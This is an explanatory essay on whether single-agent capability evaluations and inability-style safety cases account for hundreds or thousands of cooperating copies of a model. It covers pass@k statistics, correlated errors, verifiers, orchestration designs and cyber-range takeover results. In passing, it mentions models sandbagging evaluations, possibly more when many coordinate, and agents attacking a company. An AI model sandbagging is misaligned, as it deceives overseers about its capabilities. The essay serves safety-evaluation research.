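# Testing what hundreds or thousands of copies of one AI model can do together

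## Copies, configurations and the claim that a model lacks a capability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, partly to learn whether it could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. They usually test one agent at a time, meaning a single running copy of the model, with some tools, working alone. But a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on one famous mathematical problem, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. In documents arguing that a model is safe, developers may claim that it cannot do some dangerous thing because one agent, or a few, tried it and failed. That evidence does not show whether thousands of copies working together would also fail.

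The document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) describes its spread into the safety policies of the leading AI developers. The part that matters most for groups of agents is the inability argument, the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all, even with every safeguard removed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) based their *Safety case template for frontier AI* on this argument because they considered it simpler and better understood than other ways of arguing that a system won't do harm. They also observed that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or not.

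### One task for 1, 10 and 1,000 agents

Suppose a company wants to translate a program of 1,000 files from one programming language to another. It has a model, a large set of learned numbers (the weights) that does nothing until somebody runs it. Each running session is an instance, or copy. All instances share the same weights, so the thousandth is no more capable than the first. But they differ in what they have read so far, and what they write is partly random, so two copies with identical instructions can fail in different places.

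An instance can't port files just by answering questions, so the company lets it edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. This makes it an agent, which is an instance that works in a loop with tools. The harness (many papers say "scaffolding") is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and any contact with other agents.

With one agent there is little more to arrange. With ten, somebody has to decide who takes which files, how an agent tells the others that it has renamed a function they all use, and who combines the pieces at the end. The rules for doing this are the orchestration design. They are harder to get right for 1,000 agents, which could spend most of their effort undoing each other's work if they edited one shared folder without rules. "Population-scale" means hundreds or thousands of instances working on one task.

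The configuration is everything fixed in a trial besides the model: the number of agents, the orchestration design, the tools, the time, and the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit for measuring its running cost). A model can be run in countless configurations, and each test result applies to one of them, so "the model failed" means "the model failed in this configuration".

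### Four quantities inside "more copies"

Suppose one agent needs two hours to settle the conventions for the new program, six minutes to port each file, and three hours at the end to join the files and make everything run. Suppose also that an agent uses a million tokens per hour of work, and that every agent beyond the first must use 50,000 tokens to read the conventions. These figures are invented and ignore the short time the reading takes.

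| Configuration | Agents | Total tokens | Hours on the clock | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 1 | 105 million | 105 | 5.1 hours |
| Ten agents divide the files | 10 | about 105 million | 15 | 5.1 hours |
| 1,000 agents divide the files | 1,000 | about 155 million | 5.1 | 5.1 hours |
| 1,000 agents each port the whole program alone | 1,000 | 105 billion | 105 | 5.1 hours |

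The last column depends on the order of the work. Agents can't port a file until the conventions exist, or join the files until they have ported them. Setting the conventions, porting one file and joining the files must therefore happen in sequence, which takes 5.1 hours however many agents are available. This longest chain is a property of the task, and it is why going from 10 agents to 1,000 makes the work only about three times faster.

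The third and fourth rows both have 1,000 agents but differ in almost everything else. In the fourth, the company pays for nearly 700 times as many tokens and waits 20 times as long, but it gets a thousand separate chances of finishing the task instead of one. A reader told only that a test used "1,000 agents" can't tell which of the two it was.

*Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the OpenAI researcher, who works on multi-agent systems. Brown says a reasoning model does better the longer it works on an answer, but nobody wants to wait three years for one, so developers run the extra computation in parallel. He adds that this is less efficient because no single agent has the whole context. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* (许) contains a Chinese translation of a longer part of the interview, in which Brown estimates that four agents roughly halve the time and double the cost on some benchmarks.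 He also says that searching the web for a long research report divides very well among agents, mathematics fairly well, and writing a novel hardly at all.

### What "cannot" has to cover

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the inability argument in six steps. A red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) lists the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe, designs safe tasks that stand in for them, and finds that the model fails those tasks even after further training on them. The remaining steps say that this training really does bring out what the model can do, that the model will not acquire the ability later, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. For the question of one agent or many, the argument can be shortened to this:

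1. The task stands for the danger, so that a model which cannot do the task cannot do the harm.
2. The model failed the task.
3. The evaluators brought out the best performance that the model can be made to give.
4. Therefore the model cannot do the harm.

The first premise rests on the choice of task. Goemans and colleagues use hacking exercises in which the agent must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, and they compare its score with those of people at different skill levels. They test the claim that the model cannot raise someone without technical training to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. This is a sensible measure of what one attacker can do with one assistant, but less clearly of what an attacker can do by searching ten thousand systems at once. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks among the things their framework does not yet handle.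 Clymer and colleagues similarly advise developers to look specifically for routes to catastrophe that are easier for a combination of systems than for a single one.

The second premise is an observation, and usually a reliable one, because an agent either found the hidden string or didn't. But it covers only the one configuration, or the handful, that the evaluators tried.

The conclusion mentions no configuration. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a recent example, in which the claim is that the system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The example supports this claim by stating that the model refuses harmful instructions "across tested scenarios". Getting from the tested scenarios to every way somebody might use the model requires a further premise, and in the four-line version only the third premise can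 fill that role.

The third premise is about elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give. Goemans and colleagues write that elicitation can fall short because evaluators don't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). In their account, how much effort is enough depends on how sophisticated the attacker is. But whatever the standard, a model's best performance includes what it can do in every configuration that a user, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could build. If 1,000 agents with a good orchestration design can do the task, the premise is false, even if the evaluators ran their single agent perfectly.

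Evaluators already count additions much smaller than a thousand agents with a division of labour as part of a model's capability. This weakens the objection that such a group is a different system, which a claim about the model needn't cover. Goemans and colleagues warn in their template that a skilled attacker could get more out of a model by building an agent around it than by chatting with it, and that this deserves its own evaluation. A harness that connects many such agents is a further step in the same direction. At least one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists a "multi-agent setup" beside further training and better prompts as a means of elicitation, with effort to match the resources of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave that passage 75% and asked for more detail on those resources.

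A second, more practical objection is that a safety case need not consider 10,000 agents, because hardly anyone outside the large developers can run that many. Whether this is right depends on why they can't. If the developer limits how many sessions a customer may open, that limit is a safeguard, and an inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. An argument that relies on such limits is a control argument, which is legitimate but fails if someone steals the weights. If the attacker lacks the money or the hardware, the inability argument can include that limit, but the claim then has to name the attacker and the budget, and it needs revision when computing gets cheaper.

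The standard way of supporting the third premise also fits groups badly. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer train the model on recordings of people performing the task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This is feasible for one agent, but testing a thousand would require somebody to produce a demonstration of a thousand agents cooperating well. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments suit an individual system or a small collection and are mostly impractical for a large one. They suggest measuring instead how the quality of the work changes as the number of systems goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and warn that systems might sandbag more as more of them coordinate.

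It also offers a fallback: showing that the model is so far from the dangerous capability that no likely improvement in harnesses would get it there. This margin of safety is a good idea, and for a weak model it may be enough. For a stronger model, the developer can't judge whether the margin is wide enough without knowing how much capability a thousand agents add, which it has not measured.

### How a group could succeed where one agent fails

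The simplest way for many copies to succeed where one fails is to make more attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 500 attempts will most likely fail all ten attempts in a small test, giving the same result as an agent that can't do the task. With thousands of copies attempting the task, we should expect at least one success. The copies don't need to communicate, but somebody needs a way to recognise the success.

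The porting example shows division of labour, which gets the work done sooner. Because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, a program too large for one agent may also be manageable for fifty that each cover part of it. Understanding AI mentions this as an attraction of running agents in parallel.

Copies can also check each other's work. Small mistakes accumulate over a long task, and an agent that has just made one is poorly placed to notice it. A second copy that reads the work fresh may catch it. How much this helps is hard to predict, because the checker has the same weights as the copy it is checking and may well have the same blind spots.

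### Why the question became practical

In mid-2025 an evaluator had a fair excuse for testing only one agent, because getting models to cooperate did not work very well. In a podcast that Understanding AI quotes, Brown compared the AIs of June 2025 to cavemen because each worked in isolation, with nothing like a civilisation around it. He later said cooperation was difficult partly because developers had trained their reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents confused them.

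Brown says OpenAI has since changed its training. The company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train" and credited the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, but did not detail what else had changed. In the interview that 许 translated, he described GPT-5.6, released in 2026, as OpenAI's first model with a real multi-agent system. It runs four agents by default, and users can ask for more.

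This affects inability arguments in two ways. First, older findings that groups of agents do little better than one concern models that nobody had trained to work in groups, so they are weak evidence about models with that training. Second, the attacker's job gets easier. A user of an older model had to design the orchestration well, but Understanding AI reports that today's agents set up their own structures to suit the task, so much of the organising skill is now in the weights.

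Most published evaluations still test a single agent, though OpenAI showed benchmark results for GPT-5.6 with 1, 4 and 16 agents, and Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 5.5 has results for groups of up to 100. These groups are all far smaller than 10,000 agents, and Brown told Patel that OpenAI does not have very good science on how groups behave at that scale.

The press mostly calls such groups "swarms". The word became common after July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. Some critics find the word needlessly frightening. A more practical problem is that this definition excludes a thousand agents that each work alone. If one of those agents succeeds at a task, the model is capable of it.

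## What independent attempts achieve without any coordination

When copies of a model attempt the same task without communicating, nobody has to design a division of labour, and no agent can confuse another. Independent attempts are therefore the baseline that any organised group has to beat. If ten cooperating agents do no better than ten working alone, the cooperation has added nothing, even if both groups do far better than one agent.

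### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds, and k the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

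Researchers call this coverage, or pass@k. For a set of tasks, coverage is the average of this quantity over the tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI reported that this Anthropic model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

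Suppose a team of five copies takes over the network in eight trials out of ten. That is no improvement on the 83% expected from five copies working independently, even though it is well above a single agent's 30%.

Independent copies can't pool their progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A copy stuck at step 18 gets no help from another copy that got past it. An organised group could share the solution, which is probably the most obvious way for it to beat the baseline.

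### Estimating coverage from a few runs

Nobody knows p. Evaluators have n runs, of which c succeeded, and must estimate coverage from those. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex:

estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k runs that contain no success. For the AISI result, n is 10, c is 3 and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

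That is higher than the 83% above, although both figures come from the same ten runs. Putting 3/10 into the first formula is the same as drawing five runs with replacement, so one failed run can appear several times in the same group. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is too low on average, whereas their estimator is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Their estimator works only for k up to n, and predicting coverage far beyond the number of runs requires further assumptions.

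An estimator that is right on average can still be far off when there are only ten runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an exact formula for the estimator's sampling error. With a true p of 0.3, ten runs and k = 5, the standard error is about 21 percentage points. Three successes in ten runs give an exact 95% interval for p of about 7% to 65%, and over that range the chance of at least one success in five attempts goes from 29% to 99%. About 83% is a fair central guess, but the data are also compatible with a model that would usually fail all five attempts.

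Small changes in the number of successes change the estimate a lot. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on this network in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 of 10. Under the simple formula, that one extra success raises the chance of at least one success in five attempts from 67% to 83%.

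The same AISI post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. But an unchanged model with a 45% chance of success per attempt would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six or more times in about another quarter, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version also solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had finished that network before.

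In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Extra copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore add almost nothing to the chance of success on this network. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimator gives zero coverage at every k, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that zero successes only put an upper limit on p and don't establish that it is zero. Even a small p can give a high chance of at least one success over thousands of attempts.

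### Why an average success rate hides the answer

Evaluators usually report one success rate for a whole set of tasks. That number can't tell anyone what a large group would achieve. Take three sets of tasks, in each of which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

| How the 1% arises | Tasks solved at least once in 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.01 | more than 99.9% |
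| One task in ten has p = 0.1, the rest have p = 0 | 10% |
| One task in a hundred has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 1% |

A thousand copies of the model are a hundred times as capable as one copy on the first set and no more capable on the last. Further attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes solves, not with tasks that it always solves or can't solve.

For a given average success rate, coverage is highest when all tasks are equally hard, as in the first row, because the coverage curve flattens as p rises. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore overstates what a group can do unless the tasks are equally hard. The correct procedure is to estimate coverage for each task and then average the results.

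Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe three programming problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. A hundred independent attempts would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once, and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

More recent agents show the same spread. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gave eleven models four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved about 98% of them, but they solved only 72.8%, because GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and none on 68. That left 44 tasks where repetition could make a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 had 66 such tasks and went from 67.1% to 79.2%. DeepSeek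 V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, had 92, and although it was well behind on single attempts (57.6%), it overtook GPT-6 Astra when both had four.

So the model that is best at one attempt may not be best at many. *Bank-World* (2026) provides a small example, in which models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Claude Opus model succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks, while a Gemini model did so on none. Yet the Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for the Opus model. An evaluator who wanted the most reliable assistant would choose the Opus model, but one worried about what hundreds of copies might do would have more reason to examine the Gemini model.

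An inability argument should therefore rest on p for each dangerous task, not on the average over a test suite. A suite with an average of 1% could contain a few tasks on which a large group is almost certain to succeed. Publishing the number of successes on each task takes no extra work and would let readers identify such tasks.

### Whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded

Coverage counts a task as solved if a correct attempt exists somewhere in the pile. To use it, somebody has to find it.

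The experiments showing that repeated attempts solve more problems are old and used weak models, but the reasoning still holds. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Each program's own test suite showed which attempts had worked, so a user could have achieved the same gain.

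*Blind Spots* (2026) reports newer results for agents that work through a computer's command line. A small model, Tmax-9B, made 32 attempts at each task, graded by an automatic checker. It solved 84.0% of one set of tasks at least once, while the far stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with a single attempt at each. On a second set, the figures were 61.8% and 62.3%. When both models had 32 attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 solved more than Tmax-9B on both sets.

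The results were very different for mathematics problems without a checker. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.44% when the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000. They then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score the attempts. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

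Voting fails here because it picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. If the right answer appears in 2% of attempts and one wrong answer in 30%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A judge model can in principle do better, but it must pick out a few correct attempts from thousands of plausible wrong ones, and the judge in these experiments couldn't. The 98% therefore measures how often a correct answer appears somewhere among the attempts, while someone who didn't already know the answers could use only about 41%.

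Hacking is one of the tasks where success is easy to recognise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" because whoever runs an exploit can see whether it works. Formal proofs are also easy to check, since a program can verify every step. Success is harder to confirm when repairing software, because a patch may stop the one known attack and leave others open. For attacks on computers, coverage therefore measures real capability, and a safety case shouldn't dismiss one success in 500 attempts as luck.

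The 83% figure may be too high for a defended company. AISI's first network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If there were defenders, the first clumsy attempt might lead them to close the route that the next four would have taken, and the attempts would no longer be independent. An attacker could avoid this by aiming each copy at a different company, which may be the more worrying use of thousands of copies anyway.

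In other fields, checking an attempt takes longer than making one. A model can write a thousand laboratory protocols in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work could take a laboratory years. If the attacker can test only ten, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of the ten selected works. An evaluator who scores all thousand against a known answer is giving the model a checker that the attacker doesn't have.

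On multiple-choice tests, guessing can inflate the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 different models was right for 98.4% of the questions, while a majority vote got 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. The paper interprets the first figure as knowledge that the group has but can't extract. I am more sceptical, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

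Checkers also make mistakes, and many attempts magnify their effect. Suppose a task is impossible for the model, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the evaluator will almost certainly record a success. A coverage figure for k attempts is therefore trustworthy only if the false-acceptance rate is well below 1/k or a person inspects the apparent successes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected solutions that were listed as correct. False rejections make a group look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety case.

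### Mistakes that all the copies share

It is only half true that sharing the same weights keeps the copies' attempts from being independent and makes the formula for coverage wrong.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder that differs from copy to copy. The remainders of two copies in the same team were practically uncorrelated, so on any given question, copies behave like independent draws, as the formula requires. However, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variation in error across questions.

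The calculation they used can serve as a general recipe. Run the model several times on each of many questions. Let A be the variance of the average error between questions, and B the variance between runs on the same question. Then

ρ = A / (A + B)

is the correlation between two copies' errors, and N copies are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones when somebody averages their answers. With ρ = 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Teams of thirty in fact reduced the error of a single agent by a median of only 1.7%. These were small models with their reasoning modes turned off, so the number may not carry over to the frontier. But even a modest correlation limits a vote or an average severely. *Odds Law* (2026) works out that at ρ = 0.1 a thousand voters have about the weight of ten.

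For pass/fail tasks, A is the variance of p between tasks, and A + B is m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. For the three sets of tasks in the table above, ρ is therefore 0, about 0.09 and 1, respectively. Correlated errors among copies are thus another way of describing unequal task difficulty. The copies fail independently on any one task, but on some tasks p is zero for every copy because they are all the same model.

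The second set also shows why ρ cannot replace the counts on each task. Its correlation is only 0.09, but 90% of its tasks remain unsolved after any number of attempts. The claim that thirty copies are worth 1.1 also does not apply to a task with a checker. If p is 0.3 on that task, at least one of thirty copies will almost always succeed, whatever ρ is across the rest of the benchmark.

Attempts can also have correlated errors for reasons other than shared weights. For one model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 because some runs had used a different version of the prompt. A slow server or a faulty test machine could likewise affect every copy started that day. Evaluators can detect such effects by splitting the attempts into several batches, building each batch's environment separately, and checking whether results are more alike within batches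 than between them.

That check won't catch a fault that is present in every batch. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router on AISI's harder network let GPT-6.2 Astra reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The model's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about its performance on that network but much weaker evidence about its performance on networks without the fault, and another hundred runs on the same network wouldn't have changed this.

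Using different models instead of copies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and finds more agreement among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares the number of tasks that no attempt solves with the number expected if failures were independent, a test that also works for copies. Ten models each made a first attempt at 280 long programming jobs, and all ten failed on 44 of them, whereas independence would predict 0.2. Much of the excess surely comes from some jobs being harder than others. But when each model had eight attempts, only 19 of the 44 remained unsolved, so most of the jobs that looked impossible after the first ten attempts were merely difficult.

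An easier way to get variety is to change how the copies run, for example by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had a hundred, because more varied attempts are worse on average but more likely to include a success. An evaluator who tunes the model for its best single attempt and then calculates what a thousand copies would do may therefore be using the wrong p. It is less certain that varying the instructions helps. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving each copy a different reasoning strategy did not improve a majority vote on competition mathematics, although this is little evidence about tasks where one success is enough.

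## Choosing how the copies are organised

Organised copies can pool their progress, which independent copies can't do, but someone has to choose how to organise them. A bad choice can make the group do worse than a single copy. If an evaluator tries only one way of organising the copies and the group fails, the cause may be the organisation rather than the model.

### The main designs

Designs differ in who divides the task, what each agent sees, who checks the work and how the results are combined. The example is again the company that wants to translate a program of 1,000 files.

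With independent agents and a final merge, each agent receives the whole program and sees and checks only its own work. A merge step then turns the many results into one. If it runs the program's tests, it can pick out the one good translation among a thousand, but if it only joins the results together, every agent's mistakes go into the final product.

In a coordinator-worker setup, one agent, the coordinator, divides the task and sends each worker some files with instructions. A worker sees its own files but not what the other workers are doing. When a worker reports back, the coordinator checks the report and either returns bad work or assigns more. After a few rounds, it assembles the program. The coordinator can catch a mistake before other workers build on it, but it has to read every report, and dividing the task badly at the start spoils every worker's output.

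Peers have no coordinator. In the most common version, a debate, every agent works on the task, reads what the others produced and revises its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, they vote or settle on a consensus. Having every agent check every other is thorough, but the amount of checking grows much faster than the number of agents, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

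A hybrid has a coordinator but also lets workers message each other. A worker that renames a function can tell the workers whose files use it without waiting for the coordinator. In a layered hierarchy, the coordinator delegates to other coordinators. If each one handles at most ten agents, 1,000 workers need 111 coordinators in three layers. None of them reads more than ten reports at a time, but a worker's discovery is summarised three times before it reaches the top and could be lost each time.

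Copies can also divide work by stage. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) had one agent explore the computer, another do the task and a third test the result. A fourth decided whether to send it back. Each agent read short summaries from the agents before it, not their full records.

Finally, the evaluators can provide only a message channel and shared files, and let the agents organise themselves. The agents may choose a coordinator, keep a list of who is doing what, or do neither. The division of labour can change from run to run, so the evaluators have to reconstruct it from the records. Shared files can replace messages. For example, an agent that finds a file already translated can move on to the next without asking anyone.

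### A controlled comparison of five designs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, a coordinator with workers, peers, and a hybrid. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most groups had three agents, plus a coordinator if the design included one. Every design had the same tools and task instructions.

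They ran all nine models on four benchmarks and eight on two more, because Anthropic had withdrawn one model by then. That gives 260 configurations. An earlier version of the paper had 180, a number that still appears in papers citing it. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst group designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group design | Worst group design |
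|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Coordinator, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Peers, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Peers, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Coordinator, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
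| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The run records help explain the extremes. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A group with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the work given to a third agent was necessary. In the finance tasks, a single agent went through its sources one after another and covered too few. The group had one agent on news and regulation, one on company filings and one on operations, and the coordinator combined what they found.

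The contrast arises because separate agents can work on a company's filings and its news at the same time, while each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. Difficulty doesn't explain it, since Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42).

Their most robust statistical finding is that groups help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is only a rough rule for choosing a design. Peers improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of Workbench, but groups gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent solved only 34.4%. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so a single result on them could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

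The merge step in this experiment joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the poor results of the independent design don't contradict the case for independent attempts as a baseline. A group that gets credit whenever one of its attempts succeeds can't do worse than any single attempt. Kim and colleagues therefore don't show that any of their designs beats repeated attempts with a good checker.

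It is also unclear whether the designs had equal amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total reasoning tokens, but they also report averages of 7.2 turns for a single agent, 27.7 for a group with a coordinator and 44.3 for a hybrid. The single agent could take at most ten steps. With a coordinator, three workers could each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, for a total of 45. The hybrid's success rate was almost the same as the single agent's (45.2% against 46.6%), but it had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens.

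Some of the 81% gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing. The losses in PlanCraft are harder to dismiss, because the groups did worse despite having more computing available. However, the workers had only three steps per round, and the task needs an unbroken sequence of steps, so a higher limit might have reduced the losses.

The paper's figures on how errors spread also need care. It reports that errors are amplified 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 times with peers, 5.1 times in hybrids and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Oddly, independent agents come out worst, although they never exchanged a message and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, the groups failed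 roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful. A single agent overlooked a fact it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. With a coordinator this fell to 8.3%, while independent agents still did it in 24.1% of cases. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 3.2% with peers, but in 12.4% with a hybrid of the two. So a coordinator can catch omissions that a lone agent misses, but adding a second channel of communication creates new mistakes.

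The best design varied among newer models. On the web research tasks, GPT-5.2 did equally well with a coordinator and with peers (48%, against 45% alone). Gemini 3.0 Pro did best with peers (50%, against 36% alone) and Gemini 3.0 Flash with a coordinator (48%, against 34% alone). The equation that Kim and colleagues had fitted to their earlier results wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three. Evaluators will probably have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

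Giving every design the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show the best each design can do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that instructions written for a particular design might change the results. An attacker would write instructions for whichever design worked best, so a safety case has to cover what the designs can do with much more effort than the modest amount used in this experiment.

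### Letting the model decide how to delegate

None of these models chose its own organisation. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI leaves much of that choice to the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Multi-agent*, describes a root agent that receives the task and may create subagents, which may create their own. An agent can send another agent a message, give it more work, interrupt it, wait for updates, or list what each agent is doing. All the agents use the same model and tools, but each has its own context, so details from one agent's work don't clutter another's context. The root agent combines their findings into the final answer.

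By default, three subagents can be active at once. OpenAI sets no fixed upper limit on that number, on the total created during a run, or on the number of layers. An evaluator who keeps the default therefore tests a group of four, counting the root agent, even if the model could manage a larger group.

The model's most expensive setting, ultra, also runs four agents by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, compares it with one agent of the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

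| Benchmark | One agent | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating flaws in complex software) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

All three gains come where a single agent already scores far above 45%, so Kim and colleagues' threshold does not always hold. Training may be one reason. According to *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to divide work this way, whereas Kim and colleagues imposed a structure from outside.

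But the gains are small, and ultra uses more tokens. The baseline is also a single agent, and four independent attempts might have done as well as ultra. On CWE-bench, a different set of security tasks, four attempts without cooperation raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 8.6 percentage points.

OpenAI advises using one agent when each step depends on the last, or when several agents would have to change the same thing. This agrees with the PlanCraft result. Developers can also instruct the model to delegate readily or only on request. That makes delegation a setting for evaluators to vary, since a model that rarely delegates will get a low "group" score without having worked as a group.

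Developers can now get this kind of delegation without building it themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* shows the same setting for GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has a comparable feature, Agent Swarm, for its Kimi models. An evaluator should test such a feature because it is the first thing an attacker would try. The evaluator should also test other ways of organising the copies, because the model may organise a group less well than a person who has studied its failures.

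### How Cursor rebuilt its group of agents

The experiments so far involve groups of at most 16. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes much larger groups at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Cursor had earlier used hundreds of agents to build a web browser, which worked to some extent but was far from polished. It then redesigned the system and compared the old and new versions on another task, giving each the same models and four hours.

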